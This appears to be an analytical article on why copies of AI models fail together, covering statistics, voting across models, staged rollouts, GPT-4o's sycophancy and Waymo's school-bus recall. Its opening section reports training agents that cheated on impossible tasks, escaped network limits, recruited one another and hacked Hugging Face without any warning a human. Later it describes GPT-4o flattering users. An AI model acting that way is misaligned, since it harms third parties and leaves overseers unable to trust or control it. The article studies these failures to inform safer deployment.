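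The trigger was a task an agent could not complete honestly. ExploitGym's designers had unintentionally included many such tasks, an estimated 30–40% of the target programs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the models judged some tasks impossible and that this appears to have motivated the cheating.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the discussion on the agents' message board, according to Xakep's *OpenAI опубликовала официальный отчет об июльском взломе Hugging Face* (2026). On average, each unsolved task attracted about 47 times as much discussion as each of the others. Some of the 198 may only be very hard, but the trigger is an agent's belief that its task is impossible, whether or not that belief is correct.

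### Common cause or imitation

Copies can fail together through a common cause, where each would have gone wrong even if it could not observe the others, or through imitation, where one copy's action makes the same action by others more likely. Both raise ρ, so we can't tell them apart by counting failures and have to find out what the copies do alone.

OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour back to May, when the company was training models on unrelated work. The table combines the report's chronology with Wijk and colleagues'.

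| Date in 2026 | What agents did | Had they seen others do it? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One tried to get around its network limits when it couldn't finish a spreadsheet task | Apparently not |
| 12 May | One left a note asking other agents for a missing file | Apparently not |
| 13 May | Others found such notes and began writing their own | Yes |
| 8 July | Agents set up two message boards, about five hours apart | Unclear |
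| 11 July | Hundreds left other projects to attack Hugging Face | Yes |

The first two rows point to a common cause. Agents with different tasks ran into the same kind of obstacle and broke the limits of their environment without an example to follow. An agent also searched Hugging Face early on, on 13 May, while looking for the missing file, because it reasoned that the exercise might have come from there.

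The July boards are harder to classify. OpenAI trained the internal model while the earlier board existed, so its copies may have learned in training to look for such boards. If so, the imitation in May was a common cause of what the copies did in July. An agent that copies another affects one run, but if training rewards the result, every later copy of the model may pick up the habit.

By 11 July imitation clearly mattered. After one agent had found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another had reproduced it, hundreds switched to attacking those systems. By then some agents were also assigning work. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received assignments that came from a single coordinator, directly or through other agents. Agents also recruited one another for experiments likely to make the recruit fail its own task. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes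 one agent that wrote "We should obey collective", then tried to delay, and finally seems to have been persuaded.

The common cause explains why so many agents wanted to cheat, and imitation explains why they converged on one target in one afternoon. The two are not fully separate, because copies of one model share their willingness to follow as well as their other priorities. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined partly from a general inclination to help their "peers", and a researcher told them that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The next copy to hear a bad idea is likely to respond as the last one did, whereas in a mixed group the idea will sooner or later reach a member unwilling to take it up.

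Stronger isolation would have stopped the agents from recruiting one another, but each agent with an impossible task would still have had a reason to cheat. A better training objective would have addressed that reason. It might not have been enough on its own, because even a small remaining chance of cheating matters when one success can spread to hundreds of other agents.

### Why about 500 agents did not join

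Around 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board took no part in the attack, but the timing suggests that few of them refused. Widespread refusal would have been encouraging, because it would have meant that identical copies could reach different judgements about the same proposal.

Wijk and colleagues studied 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started and were active during it. Over 90% of them quickly joined in. At most about 53 stayed out, so some 450 of the 500 non-participants must have come from the other 670 or so agents on the board. Those agents had either finished before the attack or arrived too late to be counted among the 533. Late arrivals tended to join very quickly, so most of the 450 had probably finished before the attack began. This inference relies on rounded totals, but it fits the finding that nearly all agents joined once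 the attack was under way.

The 90% figure needs some caution. Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and they warn that these agents were often unreliable. Some of the agents counted as participants may also have helped only briefly.

The agents that never reached the board far outnumber the 500 and deserve as much attention. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the lowest figure that "tens of thousands" allows, and spread the tasks evenly, between 6,000 and 8,000 agents had an impossible task. At most a fifth of those found the board. The agents came from several models, their runs differed in length and in random choices, and some no doubt gave up or tried to cheat alone. The shared trigger, an impossible task, therefore led only a minority of these agents to the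 board, but nearly all the agents present when the attack began took part in it. A forecast based on agents working alone would have badly underestimated the number that attacked.

The size of the group also failed to provide a safeguard. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the case, at least 20 agents questioned whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating, but METR found no evidence that any of the 1,200 tried to warn a human. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of trying, the chance that none would was less than one in 100,000. The agents may have had no obvious way to warn anyone. But an operator that relies on copies to report each other's misconduct needs at least a few to behave differently from the rest, and copies of one model may all keep quiet for the same reason.

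## Whether using different models keeps errors separate

Copies of one model tend to make the same error, so an obvious remedy is to use different models. An operator can split its fleet among them, which confines an error in one model to part of the fleet. Or it can have several models work on the same decision and take a majority vote.

Both methods rely on the models making different errors. A correlation of 0.01 gave the fleet of 4,000 robots an effective size of 98. If the company divides the robots equally among four models whose failures are unrelated, the effective size rises to about 364. If failures across different models are still half as correlated as failures within the same model, the effective size rises to only about 154.

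### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this question with N-version programming, an idea from 1978 in which several teams write the same program separately. The system runs every version and uses the answer most of them give. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 runs, and their failures are independent, two or more fail on the same run only about three times in 100 million.

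*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. The program had to read radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

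Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two tests, eight programs failed together.

The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so the students had not just picked up bad habits from the same teachers. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer allowed for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees.

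Some advocates of N-version programming attacked Knight and Leveson's experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misrepresenting it. Knight and Leveson had studied one small task and concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless.

### The same task given to AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In the million tests that followed, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together in 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

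Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so the program needs the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger if the points lie almost in a line. Different agents made this mistake in all three programming languages.

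Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend the method, because a vote of three programs failed 131 times on average and a single program 387 times. That average combines two very different effects. Their published totals fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. A vote then fails on those inputs whenever at least two of its three members belong to the 18, which is true of 31% of all possible trios. On that reading, the averages divide as follows:

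| Failures per million tests | One program | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| On the 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| On all other inputs | 230 | Less than 1 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed nearly all the isolated failures but only a sixth of the shared ones. Most of the isolated failures came from one program that was wrong about 1% of the time.

Let w be the share of available programs that get a particular input wrong. If the pool is large, a vote of three drawn from it at random fails with probability

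3w² − 2w³

When fewer than half of the programs are wrong on an input, a majority vote of three is wrong less often than a single program, and larger votes are wrong even less often. A vote of all 48 programs would have been right on each of the 419 inputs, by 30 to 18. When more than half are wrong, voting increases the error rate. If 60% of programs are wrong, a vote of three is wrong 65% of the time, and a larger vote is wrong more often.

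### How much voting gains in practice

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks. They had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, excluding those that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed. A program counted as reliable on a problem if it passed every test. They calculated how much a majority vote would raise reliability if the programs failed independently, and what fraction of that gain the vote actually achieved.

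Votes of three achieved 0.43 of the possible gain and votes of five achieved 0.44. When all the programs in a vote came from the same model, the fractions were 0.27 and 0.24. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the prompt. The absolute improvement was small, from 0.88 for an average program to 0.91 for a vote of five.

Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Programs that failed on different inputs also often had the same underlying fault. On one problem about connected squares in a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions and ignored how the squares were arranged.

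No combination of models beat the best single one. The strongest pair, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a larger gap on a legal test, where a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer.

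An operator should therefore compare a vote with the best model it could buy, since a vote can easily beat its average member. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, so today's best systems may behave differently.

### Shared wrong answers

The Colombian result is typical of multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Every pair of models on one public leaderboard agreed more often than they would have by guessing at random, as did 97.5% of pairs on another. Models from the same developer agreed more, as did models of similar size.

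More accurate models also agreed more in their errors. This seems to conflict with the programming results, where Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. The first finding concerns whether models choose the same wrong answer, and the second concerns how much their failed tests overlap, so both could be true. But it isn't safe to assume that errors will become more independent as models improve.

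*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. Each of the 160 had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among these at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%.

Commercial systems show the same pattern. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues) analysed services sold between 2020 and 2022 for recognising speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of texts. On one sentiment dataset, services from Amazon, Baidu and Google had error rates between 11% and 18%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 0.3% of the texts, but they failed together on 6.5%. Upgrades did little to reduce these shared failures. When a service improved,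 27% of its earlier errors were on items that every competitor also got wrong, but such items made up only 10% of the errors it corrected.

Shared training data can produce such blind spots even if developers work separately. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) considers a small group of people who happen to be missing from a dataset. Suppose the group makes up one person in a thousand and five companies all train on the same random sample of 1,000 people. The sample has a 37% chance of containing nobody from the group, in which case all five models may fail its members. If each company draws its own random sample, the chance that all five samples miss the group is below 1%.

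### Forecasts, and the people who might copy them

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. Spiro describes the three models as effectively one oracle with some noise, and cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

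Part of the 0.77 correlation would appear even if the forecasters had nothing in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone, so two ideal forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will have perfectly correlated errors. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

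Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but they also moved towards the truth. Once Spiro allowed for that, the models had no statistically significant influence. A modest influence is still possible, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models, so they were unlikely to defer to a chatbot.

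The bias may instead have passed from humans to models. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters' errors across five subject areas already resembled the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from their training data. This is plausible, but a correlation across five points is weak evidence.

### How much agreement to expect

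Spiro's coin problem is one form of a more general difficulty. We can't say that models agree too much unless we know how much they would agree if they were independent.

Suppose half of a robot's deliveries are easy and never go wrong, while the other half are hard and go wrong 40% of the time. A second model has the same record and, on any given hard delivery, fails independently of the first. Each model fails on 20% of deliveries overall. Multiplying the two rates predicts that both will fail on 4%, but they actually do so on 8%, because the failures all fall in the hard half. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a standard formula for this:

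chance that both fail = product of the average failure rates + covariance of the failure rates across situations

Here, the product and the covariance are both 0.04.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyses the data behind *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* with a baseline that accounts for each question's difficulty. Much of the models' excess agreement disappears, and for some pairs it becomes slightly negative. The paper also proves that a baseline with enough hidden features can explain any pattern of shared failures as independence.

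However, nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for a language model, so Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. OpenAI's models looked uncorrelated when analysed alone, because any question they all failed counted as hard. The correlation appeared once the analysis included other developers' models, some of which had answered those questions correctly. Jo and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether the 72 models in one of their datasets are independent or so alike that the method can't detect the correlation. Toups and colleagues had refused to correct for difficulty for a related reason, which is that a question may be hard for one kind of model and easy for another.

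An operator deciding whether to rely on a second model can largely ignore this dispute. Knight and Leveson write that, from an operational viewpoint, "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input". In the delivery example, a company that expected both models to fail on 4% of jobs would face twice as many joint failures as it planned for, whether the models or the addresses were to blame. The choice of baseline matters more to someone trying to reduce the overlap. If the overlap comes from shared training data, different data might help, but if the task is hard for every kind of model, buying another one will achieve little.

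### When everyone uses the most accurate algorithm

Separate companies may also end up with the same model because each wants the best available. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that this can leave them collectively worse off. In Cohen and colleagues' summary of the result, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still reduce overall welfare compared with noisier, independent judgements.

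Suppose two firms each want to hire one person from a large pool. One candidate is worth 10 to whichever firm hires her, and everyone else is worth 6. An algorithm overlooks her 10% of the time. Each firm also has its own recruiter, who overlooks her 20% of the time, independently of the algorithm and of the other recruiter. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. The table shows the expected value of a firm's hire.

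| | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 7.80 | 8.16 |
| Firm uses its recruiter | 7.76 | 7.92 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each expects 7.80, less than the 7.92 each would expect if both used their recruiters. When the shared algorithm overlooks the outstanding candidate, neither firm hires her, and this happens 10% of the time. Two recruiters both overlook her only 4% of the time.

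Critics of such "algorithmic monoculture" often make a different complaint, that anyone a shared algorithm rejects will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, find this unconvincing. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without work, however many algorithms the firms use. A firm whose first choice has gone elsewhere will hire the next person on the same list, so being rejected by one firm doesn't mean being rejected by all. Using different algorithms may change who the ten are, but without more information about the algorithms, any given group is equally likely to be left out.

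They also reject the objection that a shared algorithm deprives people of control over their prospects. Such an algorithm can make it harder for candidates to work towards a better result, but in other respects it gives them too much control, because it makes the system easier to game.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that several different algorithms contain more information than one of the same quality, and that a single algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate over untried ones. They propose combining the different algorithms into an "ensemble" that everyone uses. In the hiring example, a system that recommended the outstanding candidate if either recruiter noticed her would overlook her 4% of the time, and adding the algorithm would cut that to 0.4%.

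They are unsure whether such ensembles are practical, and the Colombian test gives some reason for doubt. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote reached only 84.3%, because voting discards correct answers that only a minority of models give. The hiring example avoids this problem because nobody in it mistakes an ordinary candidate for the outstanding one. If models also made that mistake, accepting any model's recommendation would let in more bad candidates.

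The argument about exclusion depends on a fixed number of jobs, and most specification errors have no similar limit. The number of parcels left on the pavement each day isn't fixed, so it falls if a second model handles locked gates properly. Hedden and Raghavan concede a similar point about firms that hire everyone above a fixed score, where more people get jobs if the algorithms differ. Their rebuttal is persuasive about hiring but offers little reassurance about a fleet.

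### One wrong objective for every model

All these experiments compared the models' answers with a correct reference, so they measured how often models make the same mistake in carrying out a correctly specified task. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their tests would not have revealed a fault common to all 27 programs and the reference, though they thought such a fault very unlikely. A wrong objective is this kind of fault, because a program that follows it faithfully will look correct.

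Suppose the delivery company buys models from three developers and trains each of them with the clock that stops when the parcel leaves the gripper. The models may have different architectures and training data, but at a locked gate the same reward favors dropping the parcel. If each model independently drops it 90% of the time, a majority vote of the three drops it 97% of the time. A model that would have rung the bell is usually outvoted. It may also be the weakest of the three, if it rings only because it never learned the shortcut.

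Ghanem makes the same point about AI systems that write software and check each other's work. An error in the specification passes every check against that specification, so using a checker from a different supplier doesn't help. He therefore wants people to keep authority over what the specification requires. His argument is theoretical. Its central claim is that systems built on the same foundations fail together when they write, defend and test software, which he calls a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured directly.

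Using different models can still protect against a specification error that one developer introduced in training. If only one of four models learned from the faulty clock, splitting the fleet evenly among them limits the damage to a quarter of the robots. Different models don't help if the operator introduces the error, for example by telling every robot to empty its van by noon. Copies of two different OpenAI models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but one company had trained both, so the attack is little evidence of how another developer's model would have behaved.

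Using different models can catch an error in the objective only if the objectives are also written independently. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which engineers wrote two independent formal specifications and compared them before programming began. In another project, the same person wrote all the specifications in three different specification languages, so they were independent only in syntax. The delivery company could have one team write an objective that rewards speed and another, without seeing the first team's work, define success as the customer confirming receipt. Models trained on the two objectives would disagree at the locked gate.

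The company would then have to decide what a robot does when its models disagree, and a vote may not be the best answer. Knight and Leveson mention a railway system in Sweden that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, a lasting difference between two programs disconnected the system that controlled the slats and flaps, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. A delivery robot could keep the parcel and call a person. All three designs rely on a safe way to stop and on the two programs not making the same mistake.

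## How fleet-wide updates spread an error and repair it

When an operator updates a whole fleet at once, every copy gets any new error the update contains. The operator can also correct every copy at once, which nobody can do for a city's human drivers. The harm from a bad update therefore depends on how quickly someone notices the error and how well the correction works. Even an operator that runs only one model can limit how far an error spreads by updating a few copies first and watching them before updating the rest.

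### OpenAI's update of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Not all of them will have used the new version in the few days it was available, but even a tenth would be 50 million people.

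OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, discourages sycophancy. The training rewarded something other than the candid answers the designers wanted, so this was a specification error. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

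Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of the main signal and the user ratings. The table uses invented scores in which the main signal is higher for a candid answer, while users prefer a flattering one.

| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Total, ratings weighted 20% | Total, ratings weighted 35% | Total, ratings weighted 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
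| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The flattering answer overtakes the candid one once the ratings count for more than 40%. Suppose the weight starts at 20% and two proposed changes each add 15 points. A team that tests each change separately will find that the candid answer still wins, but both changes together raise the weight to 50%, and the flattering answer wins. OpenAI's early assessment was similarly that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the combination may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

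### Why a small test didn't stop the release

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on sets of test questions, checked it for safety and had experienced staff talk to it. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The model generally did well on the test questions, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it released the model on the strength of the good results despite a few testers' unease.

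The A/B test was a small release to real users, and OpenAI took its result as a reason to launch. The company judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The ratings were also a reward signal in training, so an answer that flattered someone into pressing thumbs-up could count as a success in both training and testing. The delivery company would make the same mistake if it reused its robots' faulty clock in the test. Adding users to the A/B test would not have helped, because people did like the new version and a larger test would only have confirmed it.

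A longer test might have worked better. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user who is told that a business plan is brilliant may give the answer a thumbs-up that day and regret trusting it three months later, but the feedback captures only the first reaction.

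A sense that a model feels slightly off is weak grounds for cancelling a release, because a company that acted on every such doubt would cancel some good ones. But OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and a test for it might have measured what made the testers uneasy. OpenAI has since promised to add such tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers give direct feedback. Volunteers can describe problems that the company doesn't measure, although people who sign up to try new models may not be typical users.

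OpenAI removed the flaw much faster than it could have retrained the model. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version. It could act this quickly because it still had an earlier version that it trusted and could restore it without first understanding the error. The rollback was also a fleet-wide update, so OpenAI took about 24 hours to complete it, to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

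### The arithmetic of a staged rollout

Even a small test group in ChatGPT holds a great many conversations, so OpenAI did not have to wait long for a user who wanted praise. It lacked a measure that counted the model's response as a failure. Operators of vehicles often have the opposite problem, because they would recognise a failure at once but only a few of their vehicles meet the trigger. If a copy errs every time it meets the trigger, then

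harmful events = share updated × copies × trigger rate × time until stopped

Suppose an operator has 3,000 vehicles, each of which meets the trigger 0.002 times a day, or once in 500 days. If the operator updates all of them and takes 56 days to stop the error, the error causes 3,000 × 0.002 × 56 = 336 harmful events. If the operator updates only 5% of them, the error causes about 17 over the same period. But those 150 vehicles produce only 0.3 events a day, so the operator waits over three days on average for the first one.

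| Share updated | Events in 56 days | Average wait for the first event | Average wait for the fifth event | Chance of a first week without any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 3.3 days | 17 days | 12% |
| 25% | 84 | 16 hours | 3.3 days | 0.003% |
| 100% | 336 | 4 hours | 20 hours | Almost none |

The last column assumes that events arrive at random. An operator that watches 5% of its fleet for a week and then updates the rest would miss this error about one time in eight. It would have to watch for ten days to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event.

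The comparison between 336 and 17 slightly overstates the benefit of the small release, because it assumes that both releases last the same 56 days. In practice, an operator often acts only after it has seen several events. Suppose it suspects a shared cause after five events and then takes 18 days to remove the faulty software. The five events happen whatever the size of the release. In the next 18 days, a full release causes 108 more and a 5% release causes about five more, for totals of 113 and about 10. A small release mainly prevents the harm that would occur between the operator noticing the problem and fixing it.

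This assumes that the operator hears about every event. If it learns of only one in ten, a 5% release takes 33 days on average to produce the first report, and the chance of a week without one rises to 81%. The updated vehicles may also be driving in places or at times where the error doesn't show up. Testing 150 cars during the school holidays, for example, will reveal almost nothing about how they behave around school buses.

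Delaying a sound update can also cause harm. If the update would prevent one crash a day across the fleet, limiting it to 5% of the fleet for ten days means 9.5 crashes that a full release would have avoided. A cautious operator therefore needs a rough estimate of how likely an update is to be faulty and how bad the fault could be, including whether anyone could undo its effects.

### One patch for every copy

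The objection to treating shared errors as especially dangerous is that one patch can correct every copy. Human drivers must each learn not to pass a stopped school bus, and new drivers who haven't learned it start every year. A fleet whose cars all make this mistake for two months and then never again could do less harm than human drivers who keep making it.

This advantage is easy to estimate. Suppose human drivers wrongly pass a fraction h of the stopped school buses they meet, year after year. A robot fleet gets one bad update a year, wrongly passes a fraction s of the stopped buses it meets for 56 days, and then gets a perfect patch. Its average error rate over the year is s × 56/365, or about 0.15s, which is lower than the human rate if s is less than about 6.5 times h. But if the patch leaves a third of the error rate in place for the rest of the year, the fleet's average rises to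 0.44s, and it does better than the humans only if s is less than 2.3 times h. The objection therefore depends heavily on how well the patch works.

It also assumes that human drivers learn slowly. In Austin, Texas, where cameras on school buses record passing cars, the school district's police had issued more than 7,000 violations in the 2025–26 school year when Fox 7 Austin published *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Assistant police chief Travis Pickford said that about 98% of drivers who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, concludes that human drivers seem easier to train than a Waymo car.

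The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks. Koopman puts the area's population at roughly 700,000, so about 1% of residents received a violation. Because so few people get caught in any one semester, most people caught once would have avoided a second violation even if the first had taught them nothing. People who get caught probably pass buses more often than average, so the fines may still work. But we can't tell from the 98% how well they work, and even a fine that always worked would correct only the driver who received it.

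### Waymo's school-bus recall

OpenAI could repair GPT-4o by going back to an older version. Waymo instead wrote new software for recall 25E084, so it first had to find out why its cars drove past stopped school buses.

Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. According to the company's recall report to NHTSA, the new predictions could cause the software to classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way. The older rule then made the car drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

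Waymo had therefore not changed the rule that caused the trouble. The rule ranked getting out of the way above standing still, which did no known harm until the new predictions made cars apply it to stopped school buses. The fix reversed the two priorities, which suggests that at least part of the fault was a specification error. OpenAI's update caused trouble in a similar way, by weakening a signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In both cases, engineers who tested only the part they had changed could have found it working well.

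The recall report also suggests how a staged release can miss an error. Waymo deployed the August software broadly only in mid-September, so presumably fewer cars ran it in the weeks before. Waymo traces no event to the error in those weeks. The first known event came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Too few encounters with school buses would explain the lack of earlier events, but Waymo did not report how many cars had the software in those weeks.

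| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since the first known event |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | First known event | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an inquiry | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a hotfix, an urgent patch outside its normal schedule | 38 |
| 5 November | The first cars receive it | 44 |
| 17 November | All 3,067 cars have it | 56 |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall | 79 |

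Waymo corrected 3,067 cars in only 12 days. Nobody could retrain 3,067 human drivers that fast, so the one-patch objection is correct on that point. But the company took 38 days from the first known event to the decision. In that time, its engineers noticed that more cars were passing school buses, worked out why and wrote the new software. Waymo reported no collisions and 12 citations related to the error between 25 September and 14 November.

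Other people were slow to notice as well. A media report about a car in Atlanta led NHTSA to open its inquiry, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The Atlanta case also prompted the Austin school district to check its own camera footage, where it found about 20 cases dating back to August. Pickford said in Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that none of the district's bus drivers had reported a Waymo car, which means a district without cameras might have found nothing.

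The staged hotfix also left some cars with the old software for up to 12 days. If Waymo updated them at an even pace, on average half the fleet still had the old software during that time. At the invented rate of six events a day, an immediate release could have prevented 36 events. Waymo presumably accepted the delay because a rushed patch can introduce a new error.

This may explain part of Waymo's dispute with the school district. In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district complained that five of the 19 violations it had recorded occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of the five, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the five cars may not yet have had the hotfix, but the district could hardly have known this from Waymo's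 letter.

### After the remedy

Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses after the company updated the whole fleet. Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, five more than about eight weeks earlier. That is a lower rate than the 1.5 a week the district reported in November, but the numbers are small and the period included the Christmas holidays. Waymo had also brought two cars to a four-hour test with seven of the district's buses. A district official told School Transportation News in *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* that there were "another two or three violations" after the test.

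At least one of the later cases had a cause that the hotfix did not address. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. Remote assistants are people who advise the cars when the software is uncertain what to do. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account is preliminary and comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot regulate.

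Programming the car to prefer standing still over getting out of the way would not have helped here, because the car acted on a human assistant's wrong answer about the bus. Waymo could train its assistants better, but it would have to retrain them one at a time, as the objection says one must with human drivers. It could also change the software so that no single answer is enough to send a car past a stop arm. That change would reach every car, but only after someone had recognised the problem, and it would leave other causes of error in place.

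Koopman suspects that there were other causes from the start. He argues that Waymo's explanation does not match the videos. Many show cars that neither stopped nor visibly slowed, whereas the recall describes cars that had stopped or were stopping. Waymo may still have described one error correctly and overlooked another. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases since May, but the error described in the recall first appeared with the August software. If any of the six happened before then, it must have had a different cause.

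On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents it had identified came after the remedy date of 17 November 2025, but it marked the total number as confidential. The query is not a finding that the remedy failed, as the website Bot Mutiny points out in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

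Without the total number of incidents, we can't tell much about how well the remedy worked from the fact that a majority came after it. The first known event was 56 days before the remedy date, and the query came almost a year after that date. Even without about ten weeks of summer holidays, the later period is five times as long. If the rate had fallen by three quarters and the fleet had stayed the same size, most incidents would still have come after the remedy. But *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo told Reuters it had received no citations since March 2026. If the incidents also stopped in March, most of them must have happened in the roughly two months before the remedy or the four months after it, with more in the later period. In that case, the remedy can't have reduced the rate by much more than half.

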